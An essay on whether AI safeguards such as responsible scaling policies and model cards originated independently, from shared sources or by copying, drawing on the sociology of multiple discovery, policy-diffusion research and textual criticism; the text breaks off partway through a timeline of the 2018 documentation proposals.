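# Who originated AI safeguards? Independent discovery, shared sources and common pressures

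## What multiple discovery is and how often it happens

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger protections once its models reach stated levels of capability. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Commentators often credit Anthropic with originating this kind of policy, but the dates alone are not enough to tell whether the other two companies copied Anthropic, had the idea independently, or took it from the same advisers.

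A safeguard is a practice, tool or rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. A single-origin story credits a safeguard to one person, organisation or event. Sociologists and historians have argued for a century over similar stories about calculus, oxygen and the telephone. They call a discovery a *multiple* when two or more parties make it independently, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus, and a *singleton* when only one party makes it. Someone who repeats a discovery after hearing of it has not produced a multiple, even if the dates are close.

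### The argument from multiples

At first the argument rested on lists of cases. In 1917 "The Superorganic", by the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, used multiples to argue that culture develops by its own momentum, regardless of which individuals are alive. Three botanists had rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, decades after Mendel published them, and Kroeber held that the rediscovery had to come when it did. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled about 150 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?"

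The sociologist Robert Merton named multiples and gave the best-known version of the argument for why they happen. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Social needs and the progress of the science itself can both direct their attention to it. Merton enjoyed the fact that his thesis was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times* had all arrived at it before him.

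Merton (1961) put forward a bolder version in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished, so later scientists had to rediscover them independently. Merton treated discoveries with only one known author as multiples that were cut short, because scientists hurry to publish when they expect rivals, and the rivals stop once the winner publishes. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among the more plausible of Merton's arguments. It also makes the thesis very hard to refute, since both multiples and singletons can count in its favour, provided one may imagine that each singleton had a rival who gave up.

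Merton himself saw part of this difficulty. A list of multiples includes only the people who succeeded, not those who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If a funder cuts the number far enough, perhaps by backing only one team, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, at least for a while.

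Merton also rejected the inference that all but one of the discoverers were unnecessary. A finding contributes to science only once other scientists notice it, and many findings are never noticed. Two or three announcements are more likely to be noticed than one. They also provide some evidence that the finding is true, although Merton admits that people have independently made the same mistake. The value of repetition is even clearer for safeguards, because a second company that builds the same protection protects its own users, even if the idea is not new.

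Merton also did not think individual scientists were interchangeable. In his view, others would eventually have made the same discoveries as a scientific genius, but it would have taken many people to match what that one person discovered.

Merton thought scientists were unreliable witnesses about who came first, because science rewards originality but also expects modesty. This matters to anyone trying to date a safeguard. He advised readers to expect a priority dispute a few pages after a biography says its subject cared nothing for priority. In one book, he found Harvey Cushing's description of the surgeon W. S. Halsted as indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later, the same book prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

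### The argument from chance

Multiple discoveries could instead be mostly luck. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this possibility in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a tree of a thousand apples. A thousand blindfolded pickers reach up at the same moment, and each takes hold of one apple at random. Some of them will grab the same apple by chance.

Each picker has a one in a thousand chance of landing on any particular apple. With so many pickers and such small chances, the probability that exactly k of them land on the same apple is very nearly

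P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ)/k!

This is the Poisson distribution, where μ is the average number of pickers per apple, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! = 1). Here μ is 1, so P(0) = e^(−1), or about 0.368, and P(1) is the same. About 368 apples go unpicked, 368 have one picker, and the other 264 have two or more. Those 264 apples account for 632 of the thousand pickers, so most pickers share an apple with someone else, even though no apple is riper than the rest.

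Price set these figures beside Merton's tally of 264 historical multiples, sorted by the number of people who made each discovery.

| Pickers or discoverers | Apples expected, out of 1,000 | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Pairs outnumber triples, and triples outnumber quadruples, in roughly the proportions that blind picking would produce. The identical totals are not meaningful, because the choice of a thousand apples was arbitrary.

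This is hard to reconcile with the view that discoveries are inevitable. For a discovery to have a 99% chance of being made at least once, μ, the average number of discoverers, must be about 4.6. But then discoveries made by four people would outnumber those made by two, and discoveries made by only one would be rarer than either. Pairs dominate the historical lists. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who did most to develop the chance account, argues in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018) that multiples are not evidence that society and culture determine discoveries, and that the individual creator remains critical. According to a reviewer of his book *Creativity in Science*, Simonton holds that explanations based on logic, genius and the spirit of the times all contradict the available data, and that chance fits them better.

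Still, a good fit to the middle of a distribution is weak evidence about its cause. Simonton himself simulated versions of the model in which researchers hear of one another's successes and failures, or in which the odds of success vary. All of them produced the same distribution of discoveries made two or three times. They differed in the number of possible discoveries that nobody makes, which historians cannot count.

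The bottom row of the table also counts against pure chance, since Merton had 17 discoveries with five or more discoverers and random picking would yield about four. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) finds the same pattern on a larger scale. It compares Merton's cases and 1,434 of Simonton's with 880 from a protein database and 624 breakthroughs that a language model identified in a large citation database. The number of co-discoverers follows a power law, in which discoveries with many co-discoverers are far more common than a Poisson distribution allows, and the paper concludes that multiples are not independent events. This would be expected if researchers could partly tell which discoveries were within reach and pursued the same ones.

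### Counting the ordinary cases

Lists of famous multiple discoveries show that they happen, but measuring how often requires a count that includes ordinary ideas too. The economist Matt Clancy brings together several attempts at such a count in *How common is independent discovery?*

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through that project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Over forty projects, that risk gives a 64% chance of being beaten at least once, close to the 63% who reported it. Being beaten to a result can therefore be a common experience among scientists even though nobody duplicates the great majority of their work.

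Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had data closer to a census. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they normally deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits show when two teams had completed closely related work before either had published. Hill and Stein found this in 2.9% of proteins for 1999 to 2017. In terms of Price's orchard, that share corresponds to a μ of about 0.06, or about sixty pickers for a thousand apples, which would leave more than 940 apples on the tree.

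In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter and colleagues identified 3,488 technical terms that entered the field's literature between 2007 and 2011 and that later authors kept using. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, since one author can publish two papers in a year, and guesses 2–3%. The researchers also compared five especially long-lasting terms with traits that evolve more than once. The papers that introduced the 2007 and 2009 terms drew on separate bodies of earlier work, like distant species that arrive at the same trait. The papers that introduced the 2008, 2010 and 2011 terms drew on a shared body of work, like closely related species that inherited much of the same material. Both kinds count as multiples in this report, but authors who have read the same work are much less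 independent.

Michaël Bikard's method gives a much lower number. He searched PubMed's 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets, and found 10,927. Taken at face value, that is about 0.03% of papers. But the method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the citing papers are available in full, so it is better for finding multiple discoveries than for estimating how common they are.

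Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, and when two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them involved true multiples, they would amount to 0.02% of about 6.3 million successful applications. But this figure leaves out people who had the same idea without filing overlapping claims at the same patent office. An inventor who sees that a rival is ahead, for example, may never file.

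Reading the papers can also show that an apparent multiple is the same authors' work published more than once. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) annotated 80 physics papers and classed 64 as parts of simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. The other 34 belonged to independent discoveries, ones whose authors acknowledged their counterparts in the text or citations.

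### If the first discoverer had not been there

The rate of simultaneous discovery is only a proxy for the more interesting question of whether anyone else would eventually have made the discovery. Clancy's rough conversion from one to the other assumes that an idea takes a year to work out and that the chance of someone else publishing it in any given year is p. If the first researcher drops the idea, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is (1 − p)^20.

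For an ordinary idea, the chance that nobody else discovers it within two decades is 67% if p is 2% and 54% if p is 3%. If projects take two years rather than one, that chance rises to 74–82%. With one-year projects and a p of 10%, it falls to 12%.

All of this assumes that p stays constant, but it may not. New knowledge can make a missed idea obvious, or the field can move on to other questions. Wars that kept scientists apart offer a few partial tests. After 1914, the share of citations going to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until peace came. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had failed to solve a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he finally asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that mathematicians there had done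 a great deal of work on such problems. So an entire national community can miss an idea for decades even when it is within reach.

The 2–3% figure does not apply equally to all research, because scientists can often tell beforehand which results will matter, and more of them pursue those results. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before work on it began, and the proteins with the highest predictions drew the most teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that several teams solved at once also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for the rest.

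Clancy concludes that when everyone can see an idea will matter, many people pursue it and a second discoverer is probably close behind. Ideas whose importance shows only in hindsight are more fragile, because few people were looking for them. The same distinction should hold for safeguards. When a new model does something alarming in public, many companies and regulators start looking for a remedy in the same week, so parallel answers would be unsurprising. A protection against a danger that nobody else has noticed yet is much more likely to be a singleton.

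### The quarrel over the sole inventor

Patent lawyers have argued about this more heatedly than sociologists, because money depends on it. American patent law, which refuses protection to inventions that would be obvious to others in the field, makes most sense if important inventions come from exceptional people. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that they mostly do not. He claimed that two or more independent teams had invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Besides Ogburn and Thomas's cases, which he counted as 148, he examined 33 famous inventions individually. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. Robert Fulton is popularly credited with the steamboat, but a historian of the subject discusses eight inventors. Lemley added that between 90% and 98% of modern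 patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers.

He also explained why this happens, and his explanation is more useful than his count for studying safeguards. New demand leads many people to work on the same need. A sudden drop in the price of a component, such as batteries, makes old ideas practical for everyone at the same time. Inventions also build on one another, so after one step the next tends to follow, whoever takes it. As more people gain access to the same knowledge, more of them can take that next step.

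John Howells and Ron Katznelson thought Lemley's history was bad. In a critique summarised on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, they disputed his claim that William Sawyer and Albon Man had invented the incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison. Lemley had cited an 1895 Supreme Court case without mentioning that the court upheld a decision for Edison that found the Sawyer and Man patent invalid. Sawyer and Man's lamps also lasted only a few hours. After Lemley replied, the two critics wrote on IPWatchdog (2011) that a sentence he had quoted in support of James Watt's rivals was not in the book he cited. They also objected that oxygen and evolution are discoveries, which nobody can patent, and so prove nothing about inventions. They considered the rarity of interferences the definitive evidence. They had checked four of the 33 cases, found errors in all four, and saw no reason to trust the other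 29.

In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley complained of insults and said his critics had addressed only four of his 33 cases. They had not challenged him on the telegraph, the telephone or the computer, and had ignored Joseph Swan's competing light bulb. He had never denied that Edison and the Wright brothers made real contributions, he said, only that they acted alone. The abstract of the published article, *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, keeps the strong claim about almost all inventions. Lea Shaver sided with him in a 2012 law review article, according to IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016).

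Neither side's numbers prove its point. The critics chose their four cases, so finding errors in all four tells us little about the rest. Interferences cover millions of minor patents, so they cannot show how often the great inventions had rivals. Lemley also implicitly gives ground in his reply. Edison surely built on other people's work and had competitors, but that is a weaker claim than that independent teams made the same invention simultaneously.

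Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same invention. Broad categories such as "the steam engine" or "electric light" have many inventors, but an invention described as narrowly as in a patent, such as Watt's particular way of condensing steam, has one. Likewise, "testing a model before release" will have many originators, while a particular test with a particular pass mark will have one. The choice of description can therefore make the same safeguard look like a multiple discovery or a single one, so a fair comparison has to fix the description before looking at who originated what it describes.

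### Four ways to be first with a safeguard

Unlike Mendel's laws, which were true before anyone wrote them down, a safeguard has to be put into practice, and people can be first with it in several ways. They can be the first to propose it in a paper or speech, to use it (perhaps privately within a company), to publish it in enough detail for others to follow, or to make it compulsory.

Different parties patented, installed and mandated car seat belts, years apart. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven patented a belt with three anchor points in the United States in 1955. Volvo began fitting its own three-point belt, designed by the engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. In 1970, the Australian state of Victoria became the first place to require people to wear seat belts. An account that names a single origin could start with any of these events, and the usual one starts with Volvo.

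The steps also don't always come in the same order. A company may test its models privately for a year before it describes the tests, and a competitor may publish a similar method meanwhile. The published record then shows the competitor as first. Structural biologists have a confidential archive that would reveal the earlier work, and inventors could once establish it through interference proceedings. AI developers have no equivalent, so the evidence for when a company first used a method is often what it later chooses to disclose about itself, which is the kind of testimony Merton distrusted.

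Independence also means something different at each step. Two researchers can easily propose the same safeguard without knowing of each other. Legislators usually know about existing practice, and the first government to require a safeguard has generally learned of it from someone who already used it. Whether a second company copied the first is harder to establish, because it takes evidence about who knew what and when. But we can say clearly who originated a safeguard only if we specify the step, since one company may have been the first to use it and another the first to publish it.

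## How to tell independent origination from copying

When several AI developers adopt the same safeguard within a few months, each adoption is separate evidence that the idea was ready, but only if the developers did not get it from one another. Anthropologists faced this problem in the nineteenth century when they compared the customs of distant peoples, and political scientists faced it later when they compared laws.

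### Galton's problem

Edward Tylor (1889), in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples to see which customs occurred together more often than chance would predict. More than thirty peoples named parents after their children; for example, the father of a boy called Bobon became Pabobon. Fourteen of these peoples also forbade a husband to look at or speak to his wife's relatives. Tylor calculated that chance would have produced about four such cases, and he looked for the explanation in causes that act on all of humanity.

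The statistician Francis Galton objected that Tylor should say how independent these peoples were of one another. Some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicates of the same original" (quoted in Gilardi 2012, *Interdependence*). If ten of the fourteen peoples descended from a single people that had both customs, there would be only five independent cases, not far above the number expected by chance.

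Social scientists call this Galton's problem. Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune wrote in 1970 that if diffusion explains why the members of a group are alike, the whole group provides only one independent observation. By the same reasoning, if three companies each worked out a safeguard alone, we have three reasons to think that others would have found it, but only one if all three took it from the same consultant's memo.

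### What political scientists made of it

In 1991 the political scientist Colin Bennett warned that similar policies in different countries do not show that anything crossed a border. Countries often adopt similar pension reforms or environmental rules in waves, and an observer can easily assume that they are copying one another. Galton had earlier warned against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that cases are independent.

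Bennett also listed four ways contact makes policies alike. Governments may copy one another (emulation), their experts may share ideas in a common network (élite networking), they may agree on joint rules (harmonisation), or outside actors may force them to conform (penetration).

Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, use "diffusion" to mean the process by which governments influence one another without coordinating, not the similarity that results. They divide diffusion into adaptation, where other governments' choices change the value of a policy, and learning, where those choices provide information about it. Diffusion is therefore only one possible explanation for a wave of similar laws.

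Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate the mechanisms with data on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They defined four:

- Learning: a city adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- Economic competition: a city considers what it would gain or lose to its neighbours by adopting the policy.
- Imitation: a city copies another in order to resemble it.
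- Coercion: a higher authority pushes a city towards a policy or away from it.

Learning differs from imitation in whether a city pays attention to the policy or to the city that adopted it first. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone get burned has learned, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

The study found evidence of all four. Cities were more likely to act if many others in their state had done so, or if their nearest larger neighbour had, though the neighbour's effect soon faded. But Shipan and Volden admit that the categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory. When a neighbouring city bans smoking in restaurants, other cities can learn from it, compete with it and imitate it at the same time.

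### Four explanations for a shared safeguard

For AI safeguards, four explanations are enough. Independent origination means that two or more actors reach the same safeguard without learning of it from each other or from a shared adviser or draft. A common pressure is an outside event or condition, such as a lawsuit, a law or a new capability, that pushes several actors towards the same safeguard. A common source is a person, group, draft or older practice from which several actors took the idea. Diffusion is the spread of a safeguard from one actor to others that copy or adapt it.

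These cover the mechanisms in the fullest of the political scientists' lists, which is in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005). The paper distinguishes five mechanisms and divides one of them, transnational communication, into four forms.

| Mechanism | How policies become similar | Equivalent for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition | A powerful country or institution forces others to adopt a policy, for example as a condition of a loan | Common pressure |
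| International harmonisation | Countries comply with a law they have agreed on together | Common source, backed by legal pressure |
| Regulatory competition | Countries adjust their rules to one another's for fear of losing business | Diffusion |
| Communication: lesson-drawing | A government studies another's solution and uses it at home | Diffusion |
| Communication: emulation | A government copies a widespread policy in order to conform | Diffusion |
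| Communication: joint problem-solving | Experts from several countries develop a solution together and take it home | Common source |
| Communication: policy promotion | An international body recommends a policy, and countries that ignore it have to justify themselves | Common source |
| Independent problem-solving | Countries with the same problem find similar answers without knowing of one another's | Independent origination, often under common pressure |

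Holzinger and Knill compare independent problem-solving to people opening their umbrellas in a rainstorm. People who put up umbrellas at the same time are reacting to the rain, not to each other. The image goes back to a passage by the sociologist Max Weber, which *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) quotes.

Common pressure can overlap with the other explanations. In the umbrella example, rain explains why everyone acted at the same moment, but not where they got the idea of an umbrella. After a lawsuit, one company might devise a protection itself while another copies it, and the lawsuit would explain the timing of both. Pressure can even encourage copying. Bennett observed that governments in a hurry are more likely to imitate without much analysis. The explanation can also change over time. Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of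 policy convergence*, note that several mechanisms may operate at different stages of one policy's spread. For example, a company might invent a test on its own and later borrow a competitor's way of reporting the results.

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, offer a model that helps explain why pressure and copying are so hard to tell apart from outside. A government replaces policy i with policy j if

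nU_j − mU_i > C/p

Here U_i and U_j are the benefits the government sees in the old and new policies, m and n (between 0 and 1) are how effective it thinks they are, C is the cost of switching, and p is the chance that an attempted reform succeeds. Suppose both benefits are 10, m is 0.6, n is 0.7, C is 1 and p is 0.5. Switching would gain 7 − 6 = 1, but the government needs a gain of more than 2, so it does nothing. If a crisis then cuts the effectiveness of the old policy to 0.4, the gain rises to 3 and the government switches. If there is no crisis but a neighbour's success persuades the government that n is 0.9, the gain is also 3 and the government makes the same switch.

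Braun and Gilardi call a wave of independent decisions "spurious diffusion" because it only looks like diffusion. They add that it requires a problem with a natural solution, since many actors would otherwise be unlikely to arrive at the same one. A useful first check on any claim of independence is therefore whether the problem has a natural solution. Several companies could easily decide independently to limit who may use a dangerous tool, but they are much less likely to have separately invented the same five-level scale with the same labels.

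### Evidence of contact

Shipan and Volden could use statistics because they studied hundreds of cities. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so anyone studying their safeguards has to work more like a historian and establish who knew what and when.

A dated draft is the best evidence of independence. If a company wrote its policy before a rival published one, it cannot have copied the published version. It could still have heard of the rival's plans from a mutual adviser, so ideally the draft also predates any contact between the two companies, direct or indirect.

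Citations are weaker evidence of copying than they appear, because they show only that authors knew of earlier work by the time they published. They may have found it after finishing their own. A missing citation is even weaker evidence of independence, because companies have no duty to credit competitors in a policy document. Acknowledgements can be more revealing. If two documents thank the same outside reviewers, those reviewers may have carried ideas from one to the other or suggested the same ideas for both.

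Ideas can also move between companies when employees change jobs. This is an obvious possibility if someone helped write one company's policy and then joined a second company before it wrote its own, especially if that person worked on both documents.

Shared advisers, funders and meetings connect organisations less directly, but researchers can count these ties. Gilardi describes research finding that large American firms from 1919 to 1979 were more likely to reorganise into separate divisions if others in their industry had done so. Later work found that overlapping boards of directors are one of the main channels for this imitation. Other researchers measure the tie between two organisations by counting the events both attend.

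Such ties show an opportunity to copy, but they may also result from similarity. Gilardi's example is a disputed 32-year study of a social network, which found that people were more likely to become obese if a friend had already done so. Critics of such studies reply that people who are alike become friends. Likewise, two companies that already worry about the same danger will tend to hire the same advisers and send staff to the same workshops. A shared adviser is better evidence if the adviser proposed the safeguard before either company adopted it.

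The remaining evidence is the actors' own statements, whose value depends on what the speaker stands to gain. We can usually believe a company that says it adapted a competitor's policy, because it gives up some credit by saying so. If a company instead claims credit by saying it had been doing the same thing privately for years, it needs documents to support the claim. Many statements fall between these, such as a remark that a policy "builds on" work elsewhere, which could mean that it took its main idea from that work or only a minor detail.

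### Shared mistakes

Scholars who edit old texts detect copying by looking for shared mistakes, a test that works even when nobody knows which scribes had access to which manuscripts. According to the University of Zurich's *Stemmatology*, the philologist Gaston Paris established the idea in the 1870s, and in 1927 Paul Maas wrote the first manual that set out the method coherently.

The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives a simplified example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript, N, has the phrase *omnia existentia* ("all existing things"), which the context requires. Two others, T and S, have *divina existentia* ("divine existing things"). This shared mistake suggests that T and S are related. If each also has mistakes that the other lacks and that a copyist could not easily have corrected, then neither scribe copied from the other, and both manuscripts must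 descend from a lost one that already contained *divina*.

The correct words that T and S share are no help, because any scribe could have got them from the original. Some shared mistakes are no help either, because two tired scribes can easily skip the same repeated word independently. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* explains that an editor should rely only on important errors that arose once.

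The obvious features of a safeguard correspond to the correct words in a manuscript. Any company worried about biological weapons may test whether its model helps people make them, so two companies with such tests need not have been in touch. An odd name, an unusual order of categories or a number that could just as well have been different is more like the scribe's *divina*, because two authors would be unlikely to choose it separately, even if it isn't wrong. The phrase "responsible scaling" is one such detail.

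Some details look arbitrary but have a well-known origin. If two companies both require staff to report incidents within 72 hours, each may have taken the number from European data protection law, which sets that deadline for reporting data breaches. They would then share a public source and might never have spoken to each other.

A scribe was supposed to reproduce the text, but a company may prefer to rename what it borrows. The absence of shared oddities is therefore poor evidence of independence, even though their presence is good evidence of contact. Even with manuscripts, the method depends on judging which mistakes two scribes could have made independently. Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris, rejected it in 1928 and advocated editing from the single best manuscript instead.

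### How much close dates prove

Suppose a company publishes a safeguard that n other companies could also think of, and each of them reaches the idea independently at a rate of λ a year. If the rate is constant, the chance that a particular company has not reached it after w years is e^(−λw). The chance that none of the n companies has is e^(−nλw). So the chance that at least one follows within w years, without any copying, is

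1 − e^(−nλw)

Clancy favours a rate of 2–3% a year for ordinary research ideas. That rate covers all rivals together, so with ten rivals λ is about 0.0025 for each. The other rates below are illustrations.

| Rate λ for each of ten companies | At least one follows within six months | At least one follows within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 (ordinary research idea) | 1% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 39% |
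| 0.2 | 63% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99% |

At a rate of 0.2 per year, a company would take five years on average to have the idea. With ten companies, at least one will probably have it within six months.

To use this as evidence, we also need to know how often copying would produce the same gap. Suppose a published safeguard has a 70% chance of attracting an imitator within six months. For an ordinary idea, copying would make a six-month gap about 56 times as likely as independence would. If λ is 0.2, that ratio is only 1.1, so the gap is practically no evidence of copying. Nobody knows λ for most safeguards, so we can't conclude much from close dates alone.

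If a public scandal raises λ from 0.05 to 0.5 for every company, the chance of a second safeguard within six months rises from 22% to 92%, even if no company copies another. Very close dates can also count against copying. If a policy takes months to write and approve, a company that publishes two weeks after a rival must have started before the rival published, although it may have known privately what the rival was doing.

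### How much one odd detail proves

A shared detail can move the odds much further. The usual way to calculate this is to multiply the odds of copying before we noticed the detail by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(detail if copied) / P(detail if independent)

Suppose we estimate from the dates and contacts that copying is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). We then notice that both policies have the same peculiar name. Perhaps 30% of copiers would keep the name, while only 1% of independent authors would choose it. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.01 = 30, so the new odds are 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, which makes copying about 88% likely.

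Suppose the policies share only a test that almost anyone would include. If 95% of copiers and 80% of independent authors would include it, the ratio is about 1.2, and the probability of copying rises only from 20% to 23%. Suppose instead that the second policy has a different name from the first. If 70% of copiers and 99% of independent authors would use a different name, the ratio is about 0.7, and the probability falls from 20% to 15%. These small changes illustrate the lopsidedness of the manuscript test.

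The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is a guess. If the name is less peculiar than it seems and 5% of independent authors would choose it, the probability falls from 88% to 60%. One can sometimes check the guess by looking at what other organisations called similar policies before they could have seen the first one. A second shared detail justifies another multiplication only if it is a separate coincidence, so a name and its abbreviation count once.

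We also can't tell from the name whether one company copied the other or both drew on a common source. The names would also match if an adviser had suggested the name to both companies, so this calculation has to treat a shared adviser as a form of copying. To tell the two apart, we need the equivalent of the scribes' separate mistakes, or a draft by the adviser.

### Gaps in the record and loose matches

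All of this is harder when companies keep their early work private. Tylor had a similar problem. When he classified his records, he saw how fragmentary they were, and the worst problem was missing information. He was able to fill one gap by asking an expert. A rule in Australia gave a wife's parents certain parts of any kangaroo her husband killed, which led Tylor to suspect that husbands had once lived with their wives' families. He wrote to Alfred Howitt, an expert there, who made enquiries and sent back evidence of the practice. Asking former employees about early drafts could fill similar gaps in the history of a safeguard.

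Publication can also stop rivals, as Merton noted, and patents offer some evidence of this. Clancy reports that when the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted them, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%. Some of the duplication had evidently come from people who could not see one another's work. An AI developer that publishes promptly may likewise prevent the independent discoveries that would have shown its idea to be a multiple.

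Searching for parallels creates the opposite error, since someone who searches enough documents will nearly always find a false match. Suppose someone searches 200 unrelated documents for forerunners of a safeguard, and each has a 2% chance of containing a passage that looks similar enough to count. The chance of at least one false match is then 98%. A stricter definition that cuts the 2% to 0.1% lowers that chance to 18%.

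How common avoidance between in-laws appears in Tylor's table depends on how the custom is defined. He counted 66 peoples who practised it, but only by combining three different rules. In 45 cases the husband and his wife's relatives avoided each other, in 13 the wife and her husband's relatives did, and in 8 the avoidance was mutual. A writer could therefore make the custom look widespread by citing the total, or rare by citing only the 8 mutual cases.

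The remedy is to fix the definition before searching, for safeguards as for steam engines. For example, the definition "a written commitment to stop training a model if it reaches a stated level of capability without stated protections" excludes a general promise to be careful, however early. Such a promise may still belong in the history as a precursor. But if the searcher loosens the definition after finding an early promise, almost any safeguard will turn out to have several originators.

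## Documentation for datasets and models, 2018–2019

A machine-learning model learns from a dataset and often works badly for people whom the dataset leaves out. In 2017 many datasets and models came with little information about whose data they contained or which uses suited them. Within about a year, researchers proposed five standard documents to provide it: datasheets, nutrition labels, data statements, FactSheets and model cards. Some of the researchers had read one another's drafts, and one worked on two of the formats, so the five proposals are a less clear case of a multiple than they appear.

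### What each format asks for

In electronics, even the cheapest resistor comes with a datasheet that lists its operating conditions and other technical details. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed datasheets for the data that AI models learn from. Five of the seven authors, including Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research. Their draft of March 2018 asked for three to five pages on how a dataset was created, which uses suited it and, if it concerned people, who they were and whether they had consented. Gebru and colleagues also tested their questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections.

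Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) based *The Dataset Nutrition Label* on the "Nutrition Facts" panel that a 1990 law requires on many American foods. Two of the five authors belonged to a programme at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The label has seven modules, ranging from basic facts such as the file format and licence to charts of how the data correlate with outside sources such as the census. Software can produce several of the modules, which helps data specialists compare datasets quickly. Gebru and colleagues did not want datasheets automated, because they hoped answering the questions would make dataset creators think about what they were doing.

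*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) called on developers in research and industry to publish data statements, which describe language datasets. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Batya Friedman, an information scientist, both at the University of Washington, borrowed the practice from medicine and psychology, where researchers routinely describe the people they study. A data statement explains why the developers chose particular texts and which variety of a language the texts represent. It also gives the age, gender, race, native language and social class of the speakers and of the people who labelled the data. Bender and Friedman imagined a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, that adopts American software for spotting disease outbreaks on Twitter. One component was trained only on edited British and American English, so it discards most local tweets as "not English".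 With a data statement, the hospital's staff could have noticed the mismatch before installing the software.

*Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed that AI companies declare a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins in a document called a FactSheet. The researchers took the idea from telecommunications and transport, where a supplier declares in writing that a product meets a standard and reports its own tests as evidence. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may combine several models. The researchers argued that describing the datasets was not enough, because combining safe components can still produce an unsafe system.

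*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for each trained model. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. A model card has nine sections, including intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues compared the cards to TRIPOD, a medical guideline for reporting prediction models, and took the idea of listing unsuitable uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects abusive comments. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but its fifth did much better.

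Whether these five are the first of their kind depends on the definition. The definition used here is a published set of questions or headings that the maker of a dataset, model or AI service answers so that others can notice bias and avoid misuse. A looser definition would include much older work. Bender and Friedman describe earlier linguistics projects that prescribed standard descriptions for language collections, mostly to make the collections easier to find. Geoscientists presented "DataSheets" for their own data in 2006, and Gebru and colleagues cite that work in a later version of their paper.

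### Who knew of whom

The papers contain enough dates to reconstruct much of the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Bender and Friedman consult a medical reporting guideline that they later cite as a precedent |
| November 2017 | They present data statements at three universities |
| March 2018 | They speak at Microsoft, and Gebru and colleagues post their draft on datasheets |
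| 2 April 2018 | Bender and Friedman consult the nutrition-label project's website |
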